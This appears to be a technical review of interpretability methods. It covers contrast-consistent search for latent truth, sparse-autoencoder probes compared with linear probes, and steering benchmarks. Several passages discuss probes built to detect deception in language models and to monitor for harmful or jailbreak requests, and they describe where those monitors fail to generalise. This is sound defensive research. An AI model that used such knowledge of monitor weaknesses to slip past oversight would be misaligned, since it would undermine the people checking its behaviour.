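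Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let h be any yes–no property of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻ is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. They also showed that any CCS probe can be turned into one that predicts an arbitrary property with the same loss, using a corrected, symmetrical form of the loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth, although the theorems don't show that a linear probe could express every such property or that training would find it.

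The team then tested what the methods learn in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. All the label-free methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy at identifying whether a review was positive. Principal components mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so the word itself cancels out of the difference. The probes must therefore have used some combination of the word and the answer, which shows that such combinations can be prominent enough to affect what these methods learn.

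In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the answer. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt never stated her view on the final example. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies. Principal components mostly gave the right one, so the simple baseline was more robust here.

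These distractors are artificial, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice was more emphatic. But Schouten and Bloem found a natural case in COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. Their method's top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The next direction predicted the correct answers with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. Several components are therefore worth inspecting, though confirming which one tracks truth still requires some labels.

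### Random probes and the authors' reply

The original paper didn't include a random control. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) added one by measuring probes with random, untrained weights. These probes averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better of the two readings explains only a little of this, since coin-flipping on 400 test questions would get about 52 per cent that way. The rest comes from the activations, which differ so much between true and false texts that many directions partly separate them.

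A CCS author replied under the post, agreeing that future work should use this baseline but doubting that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts errors from 25 to 5 per cent. That is a large improvement, and a comparison of accuracy ratios would miss much of what CCS adds.

Roger and the CCS author disagreed more about whether the direction CCS finds is unique. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found at least 20 with similar accuracy. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92 to 91 per cent. He concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to identify the one that matches the model's beliefs. The CCS author answered that the 20 probes might all sort the statements the same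 way. If every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1), either coordinate alone classifies them perfectly, but there is only one distinction to find. Roger's post reports the probes' accuracy, but measuring how often they disagree on individual questions would help settle this.

Roger also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. So the probes were often inconsistent on new data, though they were still accurate. The CCS author considers accuracy more important, and notes that a method that needs no labels can include the new questions in its training data. That is a fair defence of CCS as a classifier, but it weakens the argument that CCS works because truth is consistent.

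Some of the original claims held up. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate ones, so it had found something the datasets share. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that probes on a model's middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised well from easy examples to hard ones. They also generalised from contexts where the model answers truthfully to contexts where its training makes it answer something else. Farquhar and colleagues think contrast pairs may remain useful for interpretability.

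The remaining dispute is about how many truth-like features a model has. Burns has suggested there may be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

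Newer work suggests that the problem affects label-free methods in general. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared CCS, principal components, random probes and several ways of prompting on Llama 3.1 models. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the speaker's political side better than the facts. The exceptions combined many principal components.

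They also removed the balance between true and false examples that the original CCS experiments relied on. One task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on data that was 99 or 100 per cent safe, as real data might be. No method trained on that data had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, ranked the commands with an AUC of 0.87 on the larger model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Researchers who lack labels for the target task can therefore often still include a supervised baseline by training it on labels from an easier task.

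Proposed repairs have only partly helped. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately to weaken distractors. Schouten and Bloem say it improves both CCS and principal components in various settings, but Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their tests and did not think it changed their conclusions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches, without probes, for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable. This method did no better than guessing on a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the researchers invented to show its limits, and no label-free method can be expected to find a concept that only the user has in mind.

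Research on detecting deception mostly has labels, but principal components can still help explain why a probe does poorly on new kinds of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on one source of labelled data and tested them on three other kinds of deception, with AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. The researchers then kept only 100 principal components and trained new probes within them, using labels from each target. These probes reached AUCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contained the information needed, but the original probes had learned a direction that didn't carry over.

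The choice of training examples may matter more than the choice of method here, as it did for CCS. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on narrow contrasting examples seem to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers, while probes trained on more varied examples generalised better. If contrast pairs differ in length as well as honesty, CCS, principal components and logistic regression would all produce a length detector, and all three could score well on test pairs built the same way.

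## Compare with a well-tuned linear probe on a practical task

When labelled examples exist, the obvious baseline for an SAE is a linear probe on the same activations. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probably adds little, since it can only rearrange or lose the information in an activation. But labels are often scarce. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 numbers, so countless directions will perfectly separate ten training examples, and most of them have little to do with the concept. If a few latents already track the concept, a probe that can only use those latents has fewer irrelevant directions to fit.

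### How a positive result turned negative

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested this idea in 2024, during a two-week research sprint. Their post was originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They collected more than 60 datasets with yes–no labels, on subjects such as spam, hate speech, grammar and the gender of historical figures. Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 100 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples.

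They trained the probes on 2 to 1,024 examples. The SAE probe beat the best of five baselines in 27 per cent of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 examples. When they randomly flipped 30 per cent of the training labels, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on about 40 per cent of the datasets. They found no advantage when the classes were unbalanced or the test data differed in kind from the training data, but concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

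The post now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues expanded the study to 113 datasets and found no consistent benefit from SAE probes.

The more important change was in what the researchers measured, since a tougher choice of baseline doesn't explain the reversal. The post had picked the best of its five baselines by their test scores, an advantage that no real user would have. (It had also picked its SAE by test scores, which helped the SAE probes.) The paper removed the baselines' advantage, and the SAE probes still brought no gain.

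### What a win rate leaves out

If six methods are equally good and their errors are independent, each will come top on about 1/6 of the tasks by luck alone. An SAE probe competing with five baselines could therefore win on 19 of 113 datasets without being better than they are.

The post's 27 per cent is higher than that, but its five baselines probably made similar errors because they all used the same activations. If their errors were identical, they would count as a single competitor, and an equally good SAE probe would win half the time. Leaving ties aside, an SAE probe no better than the baselines could win anywhere from 17 to 50 per cent of the time.

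A win rate also ignores the size of the wins and losses. In the post, the SAE probes' wins and losses were both largest with very little data. To benefit from the wins, a user must know in advance which tasks they will occur on. In practice, the user would train several methods, compare them on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and use the best one.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this procedure and called it the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added SAE probes to the candidates, picked again, and calculated

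gain = test AUC of the pick with SAE probes available − test AUC of the pick without them

An invented example with one baseline shows how the gain can differ from the win rate.

| Task | Baseline, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, validation | SAE probe, test | Pick | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | SAE probe | +0.01 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | SAE probe | −0.03 |
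| C | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | Baseline | 0 |

The SAE probe has the higher test AUC on two of the three tasks. But adding it to the available probes would lower a user's test AUC by an average of 0.007, because a user choosing by validation results would select it on the task where it does worse and not on task C, where it does better.

### Five tuned baselines on 113 tasks

The paper's baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and small neural networks. For each baseline, the paper chose from ten settings. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

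With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the available options slightly lowered average test AUC. The team then tried 20 training sizes and 19 ratios of positive to negative examples. In some of these conditions, an SAE probe did best in validation on as many as 40 datasets, but the average gain was never meaningful.

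Some of those picks came from a tie-break. With very few examples, many methods had a perfect validation AUC, and the team's rule gave ties to the SAE probes. Ties are expected at that size because, with one positive and one negative example held out, for instance, the AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The team also admits that adding several SAE probes at once makes a bad pick more likely, since it gives them more chances to look good on validation data by luck. But when the team skipped the selection and compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, they still had a lower average test AUC under every condition.

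Mislabelled data needed a different design, because the validation labels are then unreliable too. The team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression while flipping up to half the labels. As in the post, the SAE probe had the higher AUC on many datasets, but it was no better on average. The results for scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

Both studies made data scarce by shrinking the positive and negative classes together. But for someone monitoring a model for rare misbehavior, only positive examples are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compared training on 1 to 10 positive examples plus many negatives with training on as few negatives as positives. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on a test of honesty. A comparison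 that discards the extra negatives could underestimate how well a probe works in practice.

The 113 datasets have since become sae-probes, one of the benchmarks in Chanin's audit. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it to compare a new kind of dictionary with six SAE designs, allowing each probe one or five dictionary entries. Beating six SAEs on this benchmark is some evidence of a better dictionary, but a user who wants a detector also needs the score of a plain logistic regression.

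### Let both sides use the whole text

The post and most of the paper's experiments used only the activation of a text's last token. In Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported a more favorable result for SAEs when the classifier could use every token. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. One classifier used each SAE latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling), and the other used the highest value of each entry of the raw activations. The SAE classifier matched or slightly outperformed the raw-activation classifier on synthetic prompts, but was slightly worse on prompts written by people.

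Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw activations. A latent is zero most of the time, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. But if two tokens have the raw activations (3, −2) and (−2, 3), taking the maximum of each entry gives (3, 3), which resembles neither. So the baseline had access to the whole text, but in a form that was hard to use.

Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. With max-pooled latents against the same last-token baseline, they won on 19.6 per cent. The team then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens, called attention pooling:

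score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₙ(xₙ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation for token t, and xₜ · v is the score that an ordinary linear probe with weights v would give it. The shares a₁ to aₙ sum to 1, and each aₜ is proportional to exp(xₜ · q). Training fits both v, which detects the concept, and q, which determines how much each token counts.

Suppose a text has three tokens, with values of 0, 0 and 3 for xₜ · q, and −1, −1 and 2 for xₜ · v. The third token gets a weight of e³/(1 + 1 + e³) ≈ 0.91, and the score is about 1.7. A plain average of the xₜ · v values would be 0, because the first two tokens would cancel out the third.

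The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could use attention pooling and each side used whichever of its pooled and last-token probes did better in validation. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent success had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used a single token.

These percentages are based on few datasets. None of them is possible with 60 datasets, the sample size the paper gives, but all three match a sample of 46, with 1, 9 and 4 wins. The fall from 19.6 to 8.7 per cent would then be a difference of five datasets. Even the highest of the three rates is low, since two equally good methods would each win about half the time.

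Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat a baseline that used only the last token. They pooled the latents and converted each to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on–off step and found that it made their SAE probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the studies also differ in latent selection, classifier and baseline.

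Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both sides of the comparison. They asked readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, and they called raw activations a strong baseline.

### Test on a different kind of data

A classifier can do well on data like its training data by using clues that are missing from other data. Kantamneni and colleagues made or collected out-of-distribution versions of eight of their tasks, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these versions.

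One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, and it was inactive on the French translation. The team also tried removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to a task. This raised out-of-distribution AUC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the probes had lost much more than that by moving to new data, so irrelevant latents were only part of the problem.

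Anthropic's researchers had found the opposite. When they translated or encoded their prompts, the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. They had trained their SAE on extra biology texts, while the 2024 post suggests that the Gemma SAEs failed on translations because their training data were mostly English. Whether latents carry over to new languages probably depends on the SAE's training data. The Anthropic comparison covers one subject, reports no margin of error, and uses max-pooling for both classifiers, so it doesn't show how a better-pooled baseline would do.

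### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing probes on a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. They wanted probes that would still work when users tried new jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples were out-of-distribution, drawn from different collections and using different jailbreaks. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

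The team expected the linear probe to win on familiar data but thought SAE probes might do better on new data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would have to rely on the main concepts, while one with access to thousands of numbers can pick up many small accidental clues. The results were the reverse of this prediction.

The linear probe, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single SAE latents could not fit the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Probes with around 20 latents did almost perfectly on in-distribution data but distinctly worse on out-of-distribution data.

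A probe on a few latents can fail because the SAE has lost the information or because the information is spread over too many latents. To separate these causes, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on how many latents contributed. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost this much AUC:

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
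|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the loss is negligible. On new data, a loss of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one harmful–harmless pair in 20 incorrectly, instead of fewer than one in 1,000. The reconstruction lost information about harmful requests that mattered only when the data changed. A team that tested only on familiar data would have concluded that its SAE preserved nearly everything the probe needed.

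The DeepMind team announced that it would give basic SAE research lower priority for the time being. It called its own probing results disheartening but not sufficient reason for the change. It also cited the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, as well as negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. The team reasoned that no single failure proves much, since a task may not suit SAEs, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks on which they beat the baselines should not be so hard.

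The team gave SAE research lower priority but did not conclude that SAEs are useless. It kept them as a tool, expected them to help explore mysterious model behavior, and said it might return to the research if their main problems became more tractable. It planned to compare different versions of a model and to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

### Were these tests fair to SAEs?

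The choice of layer favored the linear probe in these tests. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B throughout because the baselines did best there. If the model represents a concept with a few clean directions at layer 12 but only as a mixture of many at layer 20, using layer 20 hurts a probe limited to 16 latents more than one that can combine every number in the activation. Selecting the layer separately for each method on validation data would address this, but it would require more training runs.

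The SAE probes could also have used better-chosen latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that latents have different scales, so picking those whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples can favor the wrong ones. Suppose one latent averages 50 on positive examples and 45 on negative ones, but varies by 20 from text to text. Another is always 1 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones. The first has the larger difference, although the second classifies perfectly. Dividing each latent's activity by its typical size reduces the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that this kind of correction helps probes with fewer than 32 latents, so the 16-latent probes may have had room to improve, though the 128-latent probes probably had less.

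The DeepMind task was also too easy for SAE probes to do noticeably better than the linear probe, which scored above 0.999. The task could still show that they were worse, and the result is good evidence that SAEs lose useful information. The 113 datasets left more room for improvement, since they include hard tasks such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page.

The DeepMind team also used SAEs to clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to track question marks. The team found that all the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. It removed such differences before training any of the final probes, so part of the linear probe's success may be due to the SAE. This supports using SAEs to inspect data. Bricken and colleagues also used latents to find an accidental clue in their training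 prompts, and adding text with that clue caused both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier to make errors.

A linear probe can reveal some of the same problems, but with more effort. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often. They later ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation. The latent was quicker to interpret because descriptions of latents already exist. The researchers also expect that separate latents could reveal several clues in one dataset, while a single probe shows only the strongest.

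They found another latent that seemed to detect mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models, voting by majority, disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But over all sentences, the two were about equally accurate, and so were the original labels. A simple calculation shows what this implies. The original labels match the vote on 75 per cent of sentences overall and on none of the disputed ones. A latent that is right on, say, 40 per cent of the disputed sentences and 75 per cent overall can be right on only

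(0.75 − 0.25 × 0.40) / 0.75 ≈ 87 per cent

of the undisputed ones. The latent is useful for deciding which labels to check, but someone who replaced the labels with its output would introduce about as many errors as they removed.

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argues that tests with clean labels and little change in the data may underestimate SAEs in real deployments. This criticism of many benchmarks is reasonable. Kantamneni and colleagues did test flipped labels and changed data, but random flips only crudely imitate real labelling mistakes, which tend to follow patterns.

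### Would an ideal SAE win?

The most basic objection is that SAEs may never have been suited to these tests. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. The concept "harmful request" may be a mixture of many simpler concepts, weighted by the judgement of whoever labelled the examples. If it is the sum of 40 independent latents that matter equally, any 16 of them capture only 40 per cent of its variation. A linear probe can learn the direction of the whole mixture from the labels without finding the parts.

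Artificial data can show how much of the gap comes from imperfect SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from known features and tests how well SAEs and logistic regression detect them. Logistic regression had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Each target was a single feature, so an ideal SAE would have had a latent for it. The SAEs did worse because training had not found the right latents. But the probes were trained on more than a million labelled activations, so this comparison can't show which method is better when only ten labelled activations are available.

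Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier only on the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Surprisingly, it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. They didn't investigate further, but suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, which leaves a faint copy of every concept in the unreconstructed part. If so, a classifier's success on the latents is poor evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

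If even an ideal SAE could lose to a linear probe, the negative results are weak evidence against using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody thought to label. They are still strong evidence that current SAEs don't make better detectors than linear probes when labels exist. A team with labelled harmful requests should start with a linear probe.

### When linear probes fail too

A linear probe can score best in these comparisons and still fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial activations that represent more concepts than they have entries. In a small example of the difficulty, three concepts share activations with two entries, and at most two concepts are present at once. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1).

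Suppose the training data contain A with B, which gives the activation (1, 1), and B with C, which gives (−1, 0), but never A with C. A probe for A can learn the rule "first entry above 0.5" and classify every training example correctly. When A and C then occur together, the activation is (0, −1), and the probe misses A because C cancels A's contribution to the first entry. The activation still reveals that A is present, because one unit each of A and C is the only way to build (0, −1) from at most two concepts in positive amounts. Finding this requires a search over combinations, which a single weighted sum can't do.

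Sparse coding does this kind of search separately for every activation, while an SAE's encoder computes its answer in one step. In the experiments, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the directions also had to be learned, its accuracy was 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. Probes trained on SAE latents were not consistently better than probes trained on the activations.

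The researchers have given two explanations for the SAEs' failure. The conference abstract attributes it to the one-step encoder and reports that searching separately for each activation helps, even with an SAE's directions. The updated full paper attributes it to the directions and reports that replacing the encoder with this search doesn't close the gap. Developers would need to know which explanation is right before trying to fix the problem, but both versions report that linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations.

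It isn't yet known how often this happens in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, where sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, the linear probe 95.6 and the SAE 94.6. These tasks weren't designed to include new combinations, and the researchers knew of no public benchmark that was. A team testing a probe for harmful requests could build a small one. If the training data contain harmless medical questions only in English but harmful requests in both English and Spanish, testing the probe on harmless medical questions in Spanish would show whether it wrongly classifies them as harmful because of the language.

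### How to run a fair comparison

The following procedure applies to any new method that competes with a linear probe.

1. Choose the task and metric before training anything. A monitor that must rarely raise false alarms needs another number besides AUC. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report the share of positive examples a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the negative ones.
2. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-copies of a text in the same set. Build the out-of-distribution test from new sources, languages or combinations of concepts, and don't use it to choose settings.
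3. Look for accidental clues in the data, using latents, probes or plain reading. Give every method the cleaned data, and also report results on the original data if one of the competing methods helped with the cleaning.
4. Give every method the same choice of layers and tokens. If the new method can combine information from the whole text, include a baseline with attention pooling.
5. Spend similar effort on tuning each side. Ten settings for the baseline and ten for the new method is a simple rule, but ten settings on each of six SAEs gives the new method sixty chances to look good on validation data.
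6. Choose by validation score, with a rule for ties decided in advance, and use the test set once. If there are too few positive examples to spare any for validation, fix the settings beforehand. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for their main results.
7. Report the average gain with its uncertainty, and the win rate only as a supplement. If gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95 per cent margin is about ±0.004 for 113 independent tasks, but ±0.017 for eight. Similar tasks count for less. In the set of 113, for instance, 21 only ask whether a certain phrase occurs in a text.
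8. If the new method loses, find out where. For an SAE, compare probes on the activations, on the full reconstruction and on a few latents. A drop at the second step means that the SAE has lost information, while a drop at the third means that the concept is spread over more latents than the probe may use.

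## Compare with methods that do not look inside the model

SAEs and linear probes need a model's activations, but other methods can often do the same job without them. Someone who wants a model to write about baseball can tell it to, and someone who wants to catch harmful requests can have another language model read them. Researchers call these methods black-box because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. They also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. If a method that reads or edits activations does no better than black-box methods, it needs some other justification for the extra access and effort.

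| Job | Rivals that don't require reading activations |
|---|---|
| Make a model write about a concept | An instruction in the prompt, or fine-tuning on examples |
| Detect a concept in a text | Counting words, or asking a language model |
| Find a hidden flaw in a model | Questioning the model, or searching its training data |
| Remove a bias from a classifier | Deleting the words that carry it |
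| Stop a model from revealing knowledge | An instruction, or a filter on questions and answers |
| Describe an activation in words | Giving a language model only the text |

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it isn't black-box, but nobody has to interpret the model to use it.

Some of these comparisons can be unfair. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting a large advantage over steering. Whether that matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to control its chat assistant has no reason to care why prompting works better. But a researcher may increase a latent's activation to test whether it represents baseball, and a prompt can't answer that question. Prompts and fine-tuning also have weaknesses that ordinary requests don't reveal, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. A steering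 method could be worth using because it resists these attacks better, but its developers would have to show this by attacking both the steered model and the prompted or fine-tuned one.

### Five hundred concepts from the SAEs' own labels

The best-known comparison of this kind is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering. *AxBench* tested two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes language models' descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, the SAE method used the latent with that description.

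This choice can help or hurt the SAEs. Every concept is supposed to have its own latent, which users couldn't count on for concepts they chose themselves. But if a latent's description is wrong, the SAE has to use a latent that represents something else, while the other methods learn from examples written to fit the description.

Those methods had 144 training examples per concept. For half of them, GPT-4o-mini answered ordinary instructions with text that included the concept. The other half were normal answers from the model under test. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so a full set for one concept cost less than a cent. The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept, some of them deliberately difficult. If the concept was river banks, for example, a difficult text might discuss a bank that lends money.

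| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Steering win rate against SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to activations) | – | 0.741 | 89.0 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8 |
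| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8 |
| LAT (top component of differences between random pairs) | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8 |
| Top principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0 |
| Steering vector trained on the positive answers | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3 |
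| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

The figures are averages over the four layers, and the win rate counts a tie as half a win. In detection, "prompting" means asking a language model how strongly the concept is present. Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) scored highest, with no significant difference between them.

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose whichever latent best separated the labelled examples. So the dictionaries usually contained a useful latent, but the description often led to a different one.

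The most revealing baseline for detection is a word-count classifier, a logistic regression on how often each word occurs. It never uses the model's activations, yet it scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical habits in text written by language models, such as using the concept's most obvious words. Difference-in-means, which scored 0.942, ranks 5.8 per cent of positive–negative pairs incorrectly, compared with 8.6 per cent for word counts. That is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only the 0.942 would greatly overestimate how much the activations contribute. The benchmark can show that the described latents are poor detectors, but it provides little evidence about how well activations reveal concepts that the words don't give away.

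### One zero sinks the result

For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. The scoring was the same as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of 90 SAEs, with ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, combined by their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, print some examples. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French and then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1. An ordinary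 average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, which is reasonable, since the answer is useless to anyone visiting Montgomery.

Because the ratings are whole numbers, any answer with no zero ratings scores between 1 and 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that only between 8 and 17 per cent of the SAE's answers had no zero ratings, compared with between 45 and 89 per cent for prompting.

The steering methods even had an advantage in tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on a separate set of instructions and chose the best one. Prompting had no strength to adjust. Another language model wrote a prompt about the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. On the smaller Gemma model, ReFT-r1 scored fairly close to prompting at the earlier layer (0.633 against 0.698). On the larger one, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630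 at one layer and 0.401 at the other.

Methods that were good at detection were often poor at steering. The linear probe had a detection score of 0.940 but steered worse than the SAE. Using labels to choose latents greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. This is another reason to test a method on the task it is meant for.

Wu and colleagues concede that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to the automatic descriptions of their latents, which tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model, because none existed for the chat version. The results are strong evidence against steering with an SAE by looking up a concept in its published descriptions, but they don't show whether choosing latents more carefully would work better.

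### Latents that respond and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the usual way of describing latents selects the wrong ones. Descriptions rely on the texts where a latent is active, but a latent can respond to a word without making the model say it. For each latent, they first found the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most, by multiplying the direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. They then gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," turned the latent far up, and looked at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens among the predictions for the next word:

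output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, after steering minus before

For tokens near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly how much steering raises the probability of one of the latent's own words.

One latent in layer 8 was reliably active on "primary" but had an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers turned it up, it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". When they turned up a latent for hair in layer 22, which had an output score of 0.81, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In random samples of 100 latents per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly responded to words, those in the last third mostly promoted them, and few did both.

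Arad and colleagues then ran the latents from AxBench on Gemma-2-9B again and dropped those with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, run again without dropping any latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
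| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
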